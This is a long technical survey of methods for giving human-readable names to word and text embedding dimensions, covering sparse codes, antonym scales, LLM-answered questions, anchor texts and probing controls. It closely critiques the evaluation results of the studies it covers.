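Sparse codes avoid this limit by representing each word as a longer list of numbers, most of them zero, so only a few names apply to any one word. Many versions also forbid negative values, so that dimensions can't cancel each other out.

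Brian Murphy, Partha Talukdar and Tom Mitchell proposed non-negative sparse embedding (NNSE) in 2012. It starts from a table of co-occurrence scores and approximates each word's row x as aD. Each row of D is a pattern of co-occurrence, and the code a records how much of each pattern the word uses. Training minimises the sum, over all words, of

‖x − aD‖² + λ Σₖ aₖ

with every aₖ at least zero. A limit on the length of the patterns stops training from shrinking the codes and enlarging the patterns to compensate. The second part of the formula favours particular axes, because the sum of a vector's entries changes when the vector rotates. The entries of (2, 1) add up to 3, but if the same vector lies along the first axis it becomes (2.24, 0), and the sum is only 2.24.

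*SPINE* (2017) instead starts from a finished embedding. It trains an autoencoder, a network that converts its input into a code and learns to rebuild the input from it.

1. Add a little random noise to a word's vector, so that the code can't depend on tiny details.
2. Convert the vector into a longer code with values between 0 and 1.
3. Rebuild the original vector from the code.
4. Adjust the network to reduce a loss with three parts.

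*Evaluating Sparse Interpretable Word Embeddings for Biomedical Domain* (2020) writes this loss as

L = λ₁ RL + λ₂ ASL + λ₃ PSL

RL is the squared error of the rebuilt vectors. ASL penalises a code dimension that is active for too many words. PSL adds z(1 − z) for each value z. This term is zero when z is 0 or 1 and largest when z is 0.5, so it pushes values towards 0 (inactive) or 1 (active).

Neither method produces names, so someone still has to read the top words of each dimension, and sparse codes often have a thousand dimensions or more.

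### Labels planted in the text

In *SEMIE*, Gupta and Rao (2021) automated the naming of dimensions for small specialist corpora whose documents already have categories. One corpus contained about 800,000 complaints about cars, sorted into ten categories such as tires and seat belts. They inserted a made-up word for the category, called an anchor, at random places in each document before training. A document of n words received ½ log₂ n anchors, rounded up, so a 100-word complaint about tires would contain the tires anchor four times. Training then produced a vector for the anchor, as it did for any other word.

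After training, the method sorts the words on each dimension by value and increases the values of words near an anchor. Each word gains the anchor's value divided by how many places away the word is. If an anchor has the value 0.8, the word next to it gains 0.8 and a word ten places away gains 0.08. The method then converts the vectors into sparse codes and labels each dimension with its highest-ranking anchor.

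| Corpus | Label | Top words |
|---|---|---|
| News | Europe | holy, brighton, pope, xvi, benedict |
| Car complaints | Electrical System | speakers, audio, radio, buttons, stereo |
| Yahoo Answers | Health | stones, mothers, hypothyroidism, thyroid, nmyth |
| Yahoo Answers | Sports | abuse, hyperactivity, psychiatric, drank, suffers |

Gupta and Rao consider the labels highly coherent with the words, but the last label clearly isn't. The procedure gives every dimension a label, however badly it fits. The Yahoo codes have 1,390 dimensions and five anchors, so each label covers 278 dimensions on average. Raising values near the anchors also strengthens the association that the labels are meant to describe.

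The word intrusion tests don't show that the dimensions themselves are easy to read. Guessing would find 20% of the intruders. With SPINE codes, judges found 30 to 31% after this treatment and 24 to 33% without it. With another kind of sparse code, the treatment made almost no difference for two corpora and lowered the score for the third.

Anchors are more convincing as a way to compare two known topics. Gupta and Rao found words such as "punctured" and "groove" in dimensions that were active for the tires anchor but not the seat belts anchor. Dimensions active for both anchors had more general words, including the names of car models.

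### Naming the parts of modern embeddings

Current embedding models produce a vector for a whole sentence or document, often by averaging a vector for each word or word fragment. Tehenan, Natarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Decomposition of Sentence Representations*, use this to name the parts of a sentence vector. They approximate each fragment's vector as

x ≈ Σₖ zₖdₖ

where the dₖ are a fixed set of directions, called atoms, and most of the zₖ are zero. Averaging the fragments averages their codes too, so the sentence vector is approximately the same sum with average values of zₖ.

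Among 64 atoms for a small sentence model, one had "technical", "major" and "cool" among its top words, and in 92% of its uses the word was an adjective modifying a noun. Another had the surnames "Wheeler", "Fuller" and "Crosby", and a third had numbers such as 400 and 1500. The grammatical categories are less of a discovery than the famous Davids, because training also rewarded the codes for predicting grammatical labels.

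In *iBERT*, Anand, Alshomary and McKeown (2025) build the compartments into a model but name them only after training. Each word fragment has eight "sense" vectors, and the model represents text as a sparse mixture of them with no negative weights. Anand and colleagues then look for senses that correspond to stylistic traits such as sarcasm or emoji use. Because the mixture is a sum, they can also remove a sense to test whether the model relies on it for the trait it is named after.

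Myntti, Kanerva and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Retention in Embedding Spaces as a Predictor of Benchmark Performance*, applied ICA to 25 current models. They gave each model pairs of texts, such as English sentences and their Finnish translations, and reduced the resulting vectors to 32 components. For each pair, they then subtracted one text's components from the other's. In models that did well at matching translations, the difference tended to be concentrated in a few components.

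Researchers named the component with the largest difference by running common words from each language through the model and noting which had extreme values. For English and Finnish, one model had "quotations", "quote" and "perhaps" at one end and Finnish words, including those for "Finnish translation" and "could you", at the other. For a set of science questions and answers, another model had "worm", "needle" and "meters" at the end for answers and "education", "opinions" and "justice" at the other.

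Myntti and colleagues take these words as evidence that the components match the tasks, but concede that the quality of the explanations is "heavily model and dataset-dependent". For news summaries and pairs of contradictory statements, the words did not form a recognisable category. The Finnish example could also be named in more than one way, since a reader who saw only the English end might have guessed "memory" or "uncertainty".

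### Which names survive a second run

A name is more useful if the same dimension reappears. To check whether it does, one can retrain the embedding or repeat only the search for axes.

Zobnin trained two fastText embeddings on Russian Wikipedia with the same settings. The words with the highest and lowest values on each original dimension overlapped little between the two. After rotation onto principal axes, the overlap was much larger for the first axes, which also appeared in nearly the same order. The later axes were less stable because their strengths were almost equal, so small differences between the runs could mix them or change their order.

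Li, Matsuda and Yanaka (2024), in *Exploring Intra and Inter-language Consistency in Embeddings with ICA*, ran ICA ten times on each language's fixed embeddings, from different random starts. They grouped similar components across runs and scored each group by how similar its members were to one another, minus how similar they were to components outside the group. The scores dropped sharply below 0.8, so they treated the groups above that level as reproducible. English had 118 such groups out of 300, Chinese had 104 and Japanese had 64. A reader who named all 300 English components after a single run would therefore have given most of the names to components that did not reliably reappear.

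The reproducible components may reflect something about language in general. Yamagiwa and colleagues found axes for first names, plants, meals, and ships and the sea in seven languages, and called the meanings of the axes nearly universal. Li and colleagues ran a stricter test, in which they took the 118 best components from each of three languages and looked for statistically significant matches. About a third of the components had a match, and 26 groups of matched components covered all three languages. One group joined an English axis whose top words were "war", "army" and "navy" to a Japanese axis with the words for "trench" and "infantry". These results are good evidence that languages share some axes, but they fall well short of showing that the axes are universal.

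Some components have no meaning to name. ICA returns as many components as the user requests, and if the data contain fewer features than that, the extra components are noise. In Musil and Mareček's vectors, about 360 components had most of their distinctive words at one end. About 160 others had a few distinctive words scattered at both ends, and they suspect that these components are mostly noise.

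Myntti and colleagues repeated their analysis eight times for each of four models and ten language pairs. In two of the models, the component that separated the languages was stable for all ten pairs. In the other two, it was stable for nine and seven pairs. For English and Ukrainian, one of the exceptions, six runs produced matching components, while the other two matched only each other. Anyone who publishes names for such components therefore has to publish the fitted axes with them, because another run may produce different components.

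## The case for choosing the dimensions first and taking their values from a trained model

Names given to a trained model's dimensions may no longer fit if the model is retrained, but names chosen in advance stay the same, although their values may change. Some methods therefore start with a list of names, as Maisto did, but take the values from an existing model instead of counting words. Like property inference, these methods work on a published embedding without modifying it.

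### Pairs of opposites

In the 1950s, the psychologist Charles Osgood and colleagues studied what concepts mean to people by having them place each concept on scales between opposites. A person might place "love" at one of seven points between "rivalry" and "friendship". *The POLAR Framework* (Mathew, Sikdar and colleagues, 2020) uses such pairs of opposites as the dimensions of a word embedding.

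For each pair, the method subtracts one word's vector from the other's. It then looks for the amounts of these differences that add up to the vector of the word in question:

w = e₁d₁ + e₂d₂ + … + e_N d_N

Here w is the word's vector, dᵢ is the difference for the i-th pair, and eᵢ is the word's value on that pair. If the differences are the rows of a matrix D, the solution is

e = (Dᵀ)⁺ w

where the plus sign stands for the pseudo-inverse, which does the work of an inverse when a matrix is not square. With fewer pairs than original dimensions, there is usually no exact solution, and the pseudo-inverse gives the closest fit. With more pairs there are many exact solutions, and it gives the one with the smallest values overall.

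Mathew and colleagues illustrate the method with "Alaska" and the pairs cold–hot and hard–soft. Suppose, with fictional numbers, that "cold" is (2, 2), "hot" is (0, 1), "hard" is (2, 3), "soft" is (1, 1) and "Alaska" is (5, 4). The differences are (2, 1) for cold–hot and (1, 2) for hard–soft, so the values must satisfy

2e₁ + e₂ = 5 and e₁ + 2e₂ = 4

The solution is e₁ = 2 and e₂ = 1, which makes Alaska more cold than hard. Dot products with the two differences would be 14 and 13, which are nearly equal because the two directions overlap.

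Solving for all the pairs together also protects the values against stretching. If we triple the first coordinate of every vector, "Alaska" still gets 2 and 1. This protection requires the differences to span the whole space, and it is only partial in practice because Mathew and colleagues first scale each word's vector to length 1. The direction from "swan" to "spoon" in the earlier example had no protection against stretching.

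The disadvantage is that a word's value on one pair depends on which other pairs are in the list. Without hard–soft, the closest fit gives "Alaska" 2.8 on cold–hot instead of 2. If the second difference were (2, 1.1), almost parallel to the first, the values would be −12.5 and 15, and Alaska would come out as extremely hot. Mathew and colleagues met this problem at full scale when the number of pairs came close to 300, the length of the original vectors. The values became meaningless, and the researchers left that range out of their results.

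### Choosing and judging the pairs

Mathew and colleagues took 1,468 pairs of antonyms from two existing datasets and applied them to word2vec and GloVe. They also compared three rules for choosing shorter lists. The first picks pairs at random, and the second picks those on which the vocabulary varies most. The third starts with the most variable pair and keeps adding the one whose difference vector has the lowest average dot product with those already chosen. This should produce directions at right angles, but as printed the rule gives the lowest scores to pairs that point the opposite way. After big–small, it would favour tiny–huge, which is nearly the same scale reversed. The second and third rules did better than random choice for short lists but not for long ones.

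With all the pairs, the new vectors performed about as well as the originals on most tasks. On WordSim-353, the correlation with human ratings rose from 0.646 to 0.733 for GloVe and fell from 0.700 to 0.643 for word2vec. These results are weak evidence that the names are accurate, because as long as the 1,468 differences span the original 300 dimensions, anyone can recompute a word's original vector from its new values, as they could with 1,468 random directions.

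The test with human judges is more informative. For each of 100 words, Mathew and colleagues took the five pairs on which the word had the largest values, positive or negative, and added five random pairs from the lower half of the ranking. Three people each chose the five pairs that best characterised the word. The pair with the most votes was one of POLAR's five for 88% of the words, compared with 50% by chance. The top two pairs were both among POLAR's five for 67% of the words (22% by chance), and the top five were the same as POLAR's for 9% (0.5% by chance). The judges agreed with each other on only 2.4 of the five pairs on average, so POLAR could hardly have matched their choices much more closely.

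People can therefore see why a word's strongest pairs are relevant to it. But the judges chose whole pairs, not one end of each pair, so their choices don't show whether the embedding placed the words on the correct side. A judge could pick cold–hot for "Alaska" even if the embedding placed the word nearer to "hot".

One clear failure was "unlock". The judges preferred fee–freebie and power–weakness, but its strongest pairs included foolish–intelligent, curve–square and mobile–stationary. Mathew and colleagues blame the corpus. Mobile–stationary may have come up because people unlock mobile phones, a sense of "mobile" unrelated to "stationary". *SensePOLAR* (2023) deals with such ambiguity by using opposite senses instead of opposite words. It represents each sense by averaging the vectors that a model such as BERT computes for the word when it is used in that sense. "Right" as the opposite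 of "left" and "right" as the opposite of "wrong" can then belong to different dimensions.

### Words as sums of other words

A dimension can also stand for a single word. Templeton (2020), in *Word Equations*, builds sparse codes like those of NNSE, but uses the vectors of 3,000 ordinary words as the patterns, so each one comes with its name. The code s for a word with vector v minimises

‖v − sB‖² + α Σₖ |sₖ|

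where the rows of B are the vectors of the chosen words. The second part favours codes with few non-zero values. At α = 0.35, a word has about 20 of them.

A program picks the 3,000 words from about 11,000 common nouns, verbs and adjectives. It looks for words that resemble many others but differ from those it has already picked. Templeton adds 11 dimensions for grammar, such as the average vector of all nouns, and removes these directions from the 3,000 word vectors. Otherwise "nitrogen" might appear in the code for "carbon" partly because both are nouns. Leaving out the grammatical terms and the smallest weights, the result for "carbon" is

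carbon ≈ 0.79 nitrogen + 0.30 fossil + 0.13 wood + 0.11 global + 0.10 atoms

A reader can recognise the element, the fuel and the climate problem. Other codes are harder to follow. The code for "autistic" includes "preschool", "epilepsy" and "therapist", but also has a weight of −0.25 on "papal".

Templeton ran a word intrusion test with and without the dimension's name as a hint. People found 31% of the intruders on the original fastText axes and 77% with sparse codes built from automatically learned patterns. With Templeton's codes, they found 80% without the hint and 84% with it. So the names help a little, but most of the improvement over the original axes comes from sparse coding.

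The dimensions' names can also mislead. In a classifier that sorts film reviews into positive and negative, the 24th-largest weight was on the dimension named "shall", which counted in a review's favour. The top words on that dimension were "henceforth", "herein", "hereafter", "thereof" and "hereby", so it represents a formal tone that angry online reviews rarely have. Templeton discovered this by reading the top words, as one would for a dimension without a name. In another classifier, which predicts what kind of answer a question needs, the largest weight for answers that name a person was on "wonder", which Templeton thinks is probably noise.

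Templeton also warns that two words with similar vectors can get very different codes. The review classifier did slightly better with the codes than with the original vectors, but at α = 0.35 accuracy on analogies fell from 88% to 20%.

### Questions as dimensions

Single words make poor labels for the dimensions of sentence or document embeddings. *Crafting Interpretable Embeddings by Asking LLMs Questions* (Benara, Singh and colleagues, 2024) instead uses yes/no questions, such as "Does the input mention time?", in a method called QA-Emb. A large language model answers each question about a text in a separate call, and the answer becomes a 1 or a 0. The model's weights stay fixed, so designing the embedding means choosing the questions.

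Benara and colleagues tested the method on functional MRI recordings of three people who had each listened to more than 20 hours of stories. GPT-4 wrote 674 questions, some based on its knowledge of neuroscience and others on excerpts from the stories. Two smaller language models answered these questions about the ten words before each moment, and a linear model predicted the brain signals from the answers.

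Predictions from the questions had an average correlation of 0.116 with the actual signals. This was 5% better than BERT and 26% better than Eng1000, a table of co-occurrence statistics with 985 named words as its columns. The best of several larger language models did somewhat better than the questions. When Benara and colleagues kept only the 29 most useful questions, the correlation for one listener was 0.122, still slightly above the 0.118 from all 985 word columns. A question can evidently carry much more of the relevant information than a co-occurrence column.

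A list of 29 questions is short enough to read, as are the linear model's weights for them. For example, the weights for a question about physical settings were high in brain regions that neuroscientists already associate with places. Later brain studies use 35 questions, which *SCRIBE* (2026) describes as automatically selected from 606. The list in *Interpretable Embeddings of Speech Enhance and Explain Brain Encoding Performance* (2025) includes "Does the sentence contain a proper noun?".

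The values are correct only if the language model answers correctly. Benara and colleagues checked this on 54 collections of texts with known answers. Accuracy was fairly high on average, but for "Is the input about math research?" it was close to the 50% expected from guessing. The texts that should have received a "no" came from other quantitative fields, such as chemistry, and the models answered "yes" for most of them. Although the question was clear, a value of 1 meant something closer to "is about quantitative research".

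### Writing questions by contrast

Questions that work well for brain recordings may be useless for comparing legal documents, and Benara and colleagues needed six different prompts to generate theirs. In *A General Framework for Producing Interpretable Semantic Text Embeddings*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2024) wanted a method that works for any kind of text. They also thought questions written from examples were too general, because many texts get a "yes" to most of them. Their method, CQG-MBQA, generates questions by contrasting texts.

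1. Convert a large collection of texts into vectors with an ordinary dense model and group similar texts into clusters.
2. Give a language model some texts from one cluster, some from neighbouring clusters and some from elsewhere.
3. Ask it for questions to which the answer is "yes" only for the texts from the first cluster.
4. Test the questions on further texts, keep the best and remove near-duplicates.

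The test in step 4 scores a question by the share of "yes" answers inside the cluster minus the share outside it. Sun and colleagues illustrate this with whales and dolphins, which the questions should separate from sharks and rays, giraffes and deer, and eagles and hawks. "Does it live in water?" gets a "yes" for both whales and dolphins but also for two of the other six animals, so it scores 1 − 2/6, or 0.67. "Is it a mammal?" gets the same score. A question about echolocation scores 1, and it would also be useful for bats, which were not in any of the groups.

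They compared these questions with questions written from examples, using the same method to answer both. On seven sets of sentence pairs with human similarity ratings, the average rank correlation was 77.6 (on a scale where 100 is perfect) for questions written by contrast and 65.2 for those written from examples. Averaged GloVe vectors scored 62.7, and AnglE, the best dense model in the comparison, scored 85.9.

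Since the clusters come from a dense embedding, the questions concern differences already encoded in it and are unlikely to cover distinctions absent from it. People do not choose the concepts as they do for a dictionary or a thesaurus.

### Answers predicted from a dense embedding

Asking a language model every question about every text is expensive. Sun and colleagues estimate that using even a cheap model to answer 10,000 questions for the 8.8 million passages of a standard retrieval collection would cost $244,551, compared with about $41 for their alternative.

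They ask the language model about only 1,000 texts per question and use its answers to train a small network for that question. The network never sees the text itself. Its input is the text's vector from a dense embedding model, which they leave unchanged. For a text t, the value for question i is

yᵢ = 1 if σ(Cᵢ(E(t))) > τ, and 0 otherwise

where E is the dense model, Cᵢ is the small network, σ turns its output into a probability, and τ is the threshold for a "yes".

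This is property inference with ratings from a language model instead of people. Each dimension's question is fixed in advance, but its value is a probe's prediction of the language model's answer. That value can be wrong because the language model gave wrong answers about the training texts, as with mathematics and chemistry, or because the probe fails to reproduce its answers. If the dense vector doesn't record a detail, such as whether a text gives a particular figure, the probe can only estimate the answer from the topic.

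Sun and colleagues report that the probes match the language model's answers 96% of the time. With 9,614 questions, the remaining 4% would still mean about 385 mismatches per text. The 96% figure is also hard to judge without knowing how often the language model's answer is "no". The questions are meant to have the answer "no" for most texts, so a probe that always output "no" would match the language model most of the time.

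A doubtful answer can look plausible, as one of Sun and colleagues' own examples shows. For a trial of cocoa's effects on cognitive function, blood pressure and metabolism in elderly people, the probe outputs "yes" to the question of whether the research aims to understand or treat neurological conditions. The title mentions no neurological condition, and many readers would answer "no", but Sun and colleagues present the "yes" as a subtle distinction from a similar text about chocolate and blood pressure.

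To reduce computation, Benara and colleagues also retrained a smaller language model to read the text and answer all 674 questions at once. It gave the same answers as the larger model 88.5% of the time, yet predicted the brain signals almost as well (0.111 compared with 0.114). A model can therefore perform well on a task while getting many individual answers wrong. These errors matter little for the prediction, which combines many answers, but they matter to someone who reads a single one.

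### Similarity to example texts

*LDIR* (Wang, Shen and Huang, 2025) uses anchor texts instead of questions as its dimensions. A text's value on each dimension is the cosine between its vector and the anchor text's vector, both from a dense model. Gabrilovich and Markovitch also used texts as dimensions, in their case Wikipedia articles, but computed the values from word counts.

A program chooses the anchors from 6.8 million texts by repeatedly adding one that is far from all those already chosen, so that a few anchors cover many subjects. The average score on the seven sets of sentence pairs was 82.0 with 200 anchors and 82.8 with 500, compared with 77.6 for Sun and colleagues' questions. So few dimensions are enough partly because a cosine can take many values, while an answer to a question can only be 0 or 1.

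For example, a paper on recognising names in text has a value of 0.76 on an anchor about the same task and 0.36 on one about antenna design. Each value is defined as the paper's similarity to the anchor according to the dense model, so nobody has to guess it. But a reader still has to work out what makes the two similar. The first anchor describes a "novel, high-performing architecture" that is fast to train, so a high value could reflect the task, the type of model or the style of the title.

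Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their values are less direct and explicit than answers to questions. They tried to make the values more specific by using four encoders, each tuned for one of grammar, similarity of meaning, sentiment and inference. On three of the sets of sentence pairs, this version averaged 61.4, compared with 81.4 for the ordinary version with 500 anchors and its best encoder.

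### How many answers a person has to read

Even if every answer were right, nobody could read thousands of them. To explain why two texts have similar vectors, a reader has to go through every question answered "yes" for both. Sun and colleagues call the number of these questions the cognitive load. Their sentence pairs share 449 on average, compared with 1,467 for the questions written from examples. When Wang and colleagues kept only each text's 25 highest values out of 500, pairs shared 14, and the similarity score fell to 75.9. With only 25 values kept, the cognitive load can't exceed 25 however obscure the anchors are, so it measures how much there is to read, not how much a reader understands.

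Oda, Chuang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions*, try to shorten the reading by organising the questions from general to specific. They divide 6.8 million texts into 40 clusters, split each cluster into five, and repeat the split twice. They generate questions at each of the four levels using Sun and colleagues' method of contrast. The table compares the levels with a single round of clustering and with AnglE. The clustering task is to sort texts by topic, and the retrieval task is to find the passages that answer a query. All scores are out of 100.

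| | Dimensions | Sentence similarity | Clustering | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 213 | 66.9 | 26.3 | 6.4 |
| Level 2 | 861 | 74.3 | 32.6 | 16.7 |
| Level 3 | 3,462 | 78.8 | 36.9 | 27.3 |
| Level 4 | 13,914 | 79.3 | 38.0 | 31.6 |
| One round of clustering | 16,419 | 79.3 | 38.2 | 30.9 |
| AnglE, dimensions without names | 1,024 | 85.9 | 42.1 | 56.2 |

Asking more questions improves accuracy but also increases the number of shared "yes" answers to read. From the third level to the fourth, that number grows considerably while accuracy rises only slightly, so Oda and colleagues consider the third level the best compromise. Their choice suits sentence similarity better than retrieval, where the fourth level still adds more than four points.

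The threshold for a "yes" also affects accuracy, which is highest at about 0.3 and gradually declines above that. At 0.7, most of the specific questions get a "no" and carry little information, and an equal number of general questions does better. At a very low threshold, the model may output "yes" where a person would answer "no".

The hierarchy can also reduce how much a reader has to read. Oda and colleagues link each question to a more general one from the level above. They turn the questions into statements, then use a language model trained to predict whether one statement implies another to find the general question that the specific one most probably implies. If two texts share a "yes" to several questions about particular kinds of fly, a reader might see only one question about insects. The program still compares the texts on all the specific questions, so accuracy stays the same.

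The shorter explanation is less exact than the comparison it describes, and sometimes it is about a different subject. In an example about low blood pressure, four shared questions become two. One of the four asks whether the information has a clinical or educational context, and its replacement asks whether the article discusses physical or anatomical concepts. A history lesson has an educational context but doesn't discuss anatomy. For many pairs of levels, more than two thirds of the specific questions implied their replacements, but a substantial share may not have. The model that chose the replacements also made this check. Oda and colleagues inspected only a sample of the questions and note that a fuller evaluation with people is still needed.

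The replacements also depend on probes with very little training data. Oda and colleagues train each probe on about 100 texts, half of them from the cluster that produced the question. Each probe uses about 8,200 weights to reduce a vector of 1,024 numbers to eight and then to one. A "yes" to a general question may be inferred from a probe's answer to a more specific question and another model's judgement that the specific question implies the general one. No model need have answered the general question for that text, and the general question's own probe might have output "no".

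## Does predicting a property show that the vector contains it?

Property inference assumes that if a probe trained without any information about ducks predicts from the vector for "duck" that ducks have wings, that information must have been in the vector. Utsumi's conclusion that people can learn much of their abstract knowledge from language relies on this assumption, and so do Oda and colleagues' descriptions of how words changed.

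A probe can score well at predicting a property even if the vector doesn't contain it. A flexible probe may have memorised its training labels. Almost any predictions might get the same score. Or the vector for "duck" may contain only the fact that a duck is a bird, and the probe predicts wings because most of the birds it was trained on have them.

### Random labels as a check on the probe

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to check whether a probe is memorising. They trained probes to predict a word's part of speech, out of 45 tags, from the vectors of ELMo, an early language model that computes a new vector for each occurrence of a word. They also built a control task by giving every word a random tag. If "dog" drew the tag for adverbs, it counted as an adverb in every sentence. A probe can learn these random tags only by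 memorising each word's tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes look equally good on the real tags, but the large network could have got most of its score by memorising. Comparing selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which vectors look better. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, and that the probe uses this as a shortcut. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 review, still recommends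 the same check.

The result from part-of-speech probes does not carry over directly to property inference. Most of the words used to test those probes had also appeared in the training data, in other sentences, so memorising each word's label improved the scores. Researchers test a probe for a property such as having wings on words that were not in its training data, and memorising cannot help it predict a random label for a new word. A probe trained on random labels should therefore score no better than chance, and if it does, something other than memorising must explain it.

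Critics have also questioned what the control shows. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that reached 74% on random tags, although other tests suggested that it learned little by itself. On this view, the vectors may still contribute when the labels are random. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) finds that randomising the vectors instead of the labels is an equivalent control.

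Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the contrast between a probe that learns the task and a vector that encodes the answer. They measure what a vector R reveals about a property T by the mutual information

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

where H(T) is the uncertainty about the property beforehand and H(T | R) is what remains once we know the vector. The most accurate probe then gives the best estimate, however complex it is. But they also prove that BERT's vectors for a sentence hold exactly as much information about such a property as the sentence itself.

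Saying that a word's vector "contains" a property tells us almost nothing if it means only that the property can be worked out from the vector. As long as no two words share a vector, the vector identifies the word, and anyone who knows that the word is "duck" can look up whether ducks have wings. The same is true of random vectors. The claim is worth making only if "contains" means that a simple rule, fitted to other words, recovers the property for a new one.

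### Controls for property inference

Herasimchyk and colleagues tested that narrower claim. They took vectors from BERT's input layer, before the network mixes a word with its context. When BERT splits a word into fragments, they averaged the fragments' vectors. They divided the words into ten groups and predicted each group's norms with a partial least squares model fitted to the other nine. Then they replaced the real norms with other tables.

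- **The table predicts itself.** The input now contains every property by definition, so the score shows how well the method does with perfect information.
- **Random numbers.** This is the usual baseline, but it fills every cell, while the McRae and Buchanan norms are almost entirely empty.
- **Shuffled features.** Each word keeps its number of features but gets random ones, so the table stays as sparse as the real one.

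| | Real norms | Norms predict themselves | Shuffled features | Random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McRae (F1) | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Buchanan (F1) | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Binder (rank correlation) | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.01 |

BERT scores 0.25 on McRae, close to the 0.27 that perfect information achieves. A low score therefore doesn't show that the vectors lack the properties, and a difference in scores between two sets of norms may only reflect their different ceilings. BERT also comes close to the ceiling on the shuffled McRae features, which is 0.13 when the shuffled table is used to predict itself. This result is more troubling, because nothing in BERT should predict shuffled features.

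Two more controls replace part of the meaning and leave other structure in place. In the McRae norms, the team gave each word random categories but kept its other features. "Raven", for example, might change from a bird, an animal and a scavenger to a fruit, a musical instrument and a building. The team expected F1 to drop a lot, since word vectors are known to reflect categories, but it fell only to 0.23.

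For the Binder norms, the researchers replaced each rating with the difference in number of letters between the word and the feature's name, so "dog" and Taste get a 2. BERT predicted these meaningless numbers with a correlation of 0.71, according to the results table. The paper's text gives 0.73, but the table lists that as the score for predicting the meaningless numbers from themselves. Both figures are close to the 0.74 for real ratings, and the researchers report no significant difference.

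Three of the four researchers return to these results in *LLMs Explain't* (Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues, 2026) and conclude that the high scores came from artefacts of the method and the data, not from semantic knowledge. They write that shuffled features scored nearly as high as the real ones, but in their own figures the shuffled scores are less than half of the real ones in all three norms.

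### How the tables and the measures shape the scores

The low ceiling for McRae comes partly from rare features. Two thirds of the features belong to only one word, and a probe can't learn a feature that none of its training words has. But these features account for less than a quarter of the entries in the table. With an average of 13.4 features per word, ten correct guesses would give an F1 of about 0.85. Most of the gap between 0.85 and 0.27 therefore probably comes from the regression, which compresses 2,526 columns into at most a few dozen intermediate values. These can hold broad groupings of words but not much detail. BERT's closeness to the ceiling may mean only that its vectors contain the same broad groupings.

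The F1 of 0.10 for shuffled features is too high for the control as described. If the random features were drawn evenly from all 2,526, ten guesses about an unseen word would include 0.05 correct ones on average, and F1 would be below 0.01. An F1 of 0.10 takes more than one correct guess per word. Most likely, the shuffling kept common features common, so a probe could get some right by guessing the same popular features for every word. In that case, a probe could reach 0.10 without using the vector, and the rise from 0.10 to 0.25 is evidence that the real vectors help.

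The test with random categories is also weaker counterevidence than it looks. An F1 of 0.25 corresponds to about 2.9 correct guesses out of ten, and 0.23 to about 2.7. A single score for all features doesn't show which guesses were right. The probe may still have predicted a raven's wings and beak but failed on "fruit" and "building", as we should expect if the vectors contain the real properties. Showing that they don't would require scoring the random categories separately.

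The word-length result is probably due mostly to the measure. Herasimchyk and colleagues describe rank correlation as a comparison of feature rankings, which suggests that they rank the features within each word. With three of Binder's features, the length differences are as follows:

| | Taste | Vision | Cognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| duck | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| spoon | 0 | 1 | 4 |

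The order is the same in every row, so a probe could ignore the vectors, output the average row and get a perfect score. Longer words break the pattern, but most words in such lists are short. The same shortcut works on the real ratings to the extent that some features rate higher than others for nearly all words.

Scoring each feature separately across words prevents the shortcut, because predicting the same value for every word then gets no credit. *Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts* (2026) does this for 11 features and compares each result with 1,000 random reorderings. The correlations averaged 0.62 and ranged from 0.39 for taste to 0.78 for vision, all well beyond chance. The word-length test therefore discredits one way of scoring the Binder norms, but not every result from ratings of this kind.

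Even separate scores depend on the measure. In the Chinese study, taste and smell had a high R² but a low rank correlation, probably because the model kept its predictions close to the average. In Herasimchyk and colleagues' tests on McRae, raising the number of intermediate values from 25 to 300 increased the squared error on unseen words from 0.67 to 0.93, while F1 barely changed (0.25 to 0.24).

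### Neighbours or properties

Herasimchyk and colleagues conclude that the mapping recovers which words are neighbours, not which properties make them neighbours. Suppose someone replaced "has wings" in the training table with a made-up property, "is blick", for the same words. The probe would predict that ducks are blick exactly as well as it predicted that they have wings, because it uses only the closeness of the duck vector to those for swans and crows.

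Their evidence is neighbourhood accuracy, a different measure. For each unseen word, they found the ten words whose features were most similar according to the predictions, and counted how many were also among its ten nearest neighbours in the table the probe was trained to predict.

| | Real norms | Norms predict themselves | Shuffled features | Random numbers | Word lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
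| McRae | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Buchanan | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Binder | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.30 |

This measure separates meaningful data from meaningless data much better. On Binder, real ratings score 0.56 and word lengths 0.30, whereas their rank correlations were almost equal. The McRae score of 0.19 for random tables seems high but is almost certainly chance. A tenth of the McRae words is about 54, and picking ten of the other 53 at random would get 19% right on average. For Buchanan, with about 444 words in each group, the same calculation gives 2%. These chance levels match the reported scores so closely that the team must have looked for neighbours within each test group, so the McRae and Buchanan scores are not comparable.

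The mapping clearly recovers neighbourhoods, but it may also recover individual features. In a table of norms, words are neighbours because they share features, so a probe that predicted every feature correctly would also get every neighbour right. High neighbourhood accuracy is therefore consistent with both explanations. The measure can also fail. When the team used a neural network instead of the regression, word lengths on McRae scored 0.33 and the real norms 0.36.

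### Whether one layer of one model is enough

Some of these findings don't depend on BERT. The self-prediction scores don't involve it, and rare features and shared rankings would affect a probe on any embedding. Herasimchyk and colleagues give this as their reason for extending the conclusions to embeddings in general.

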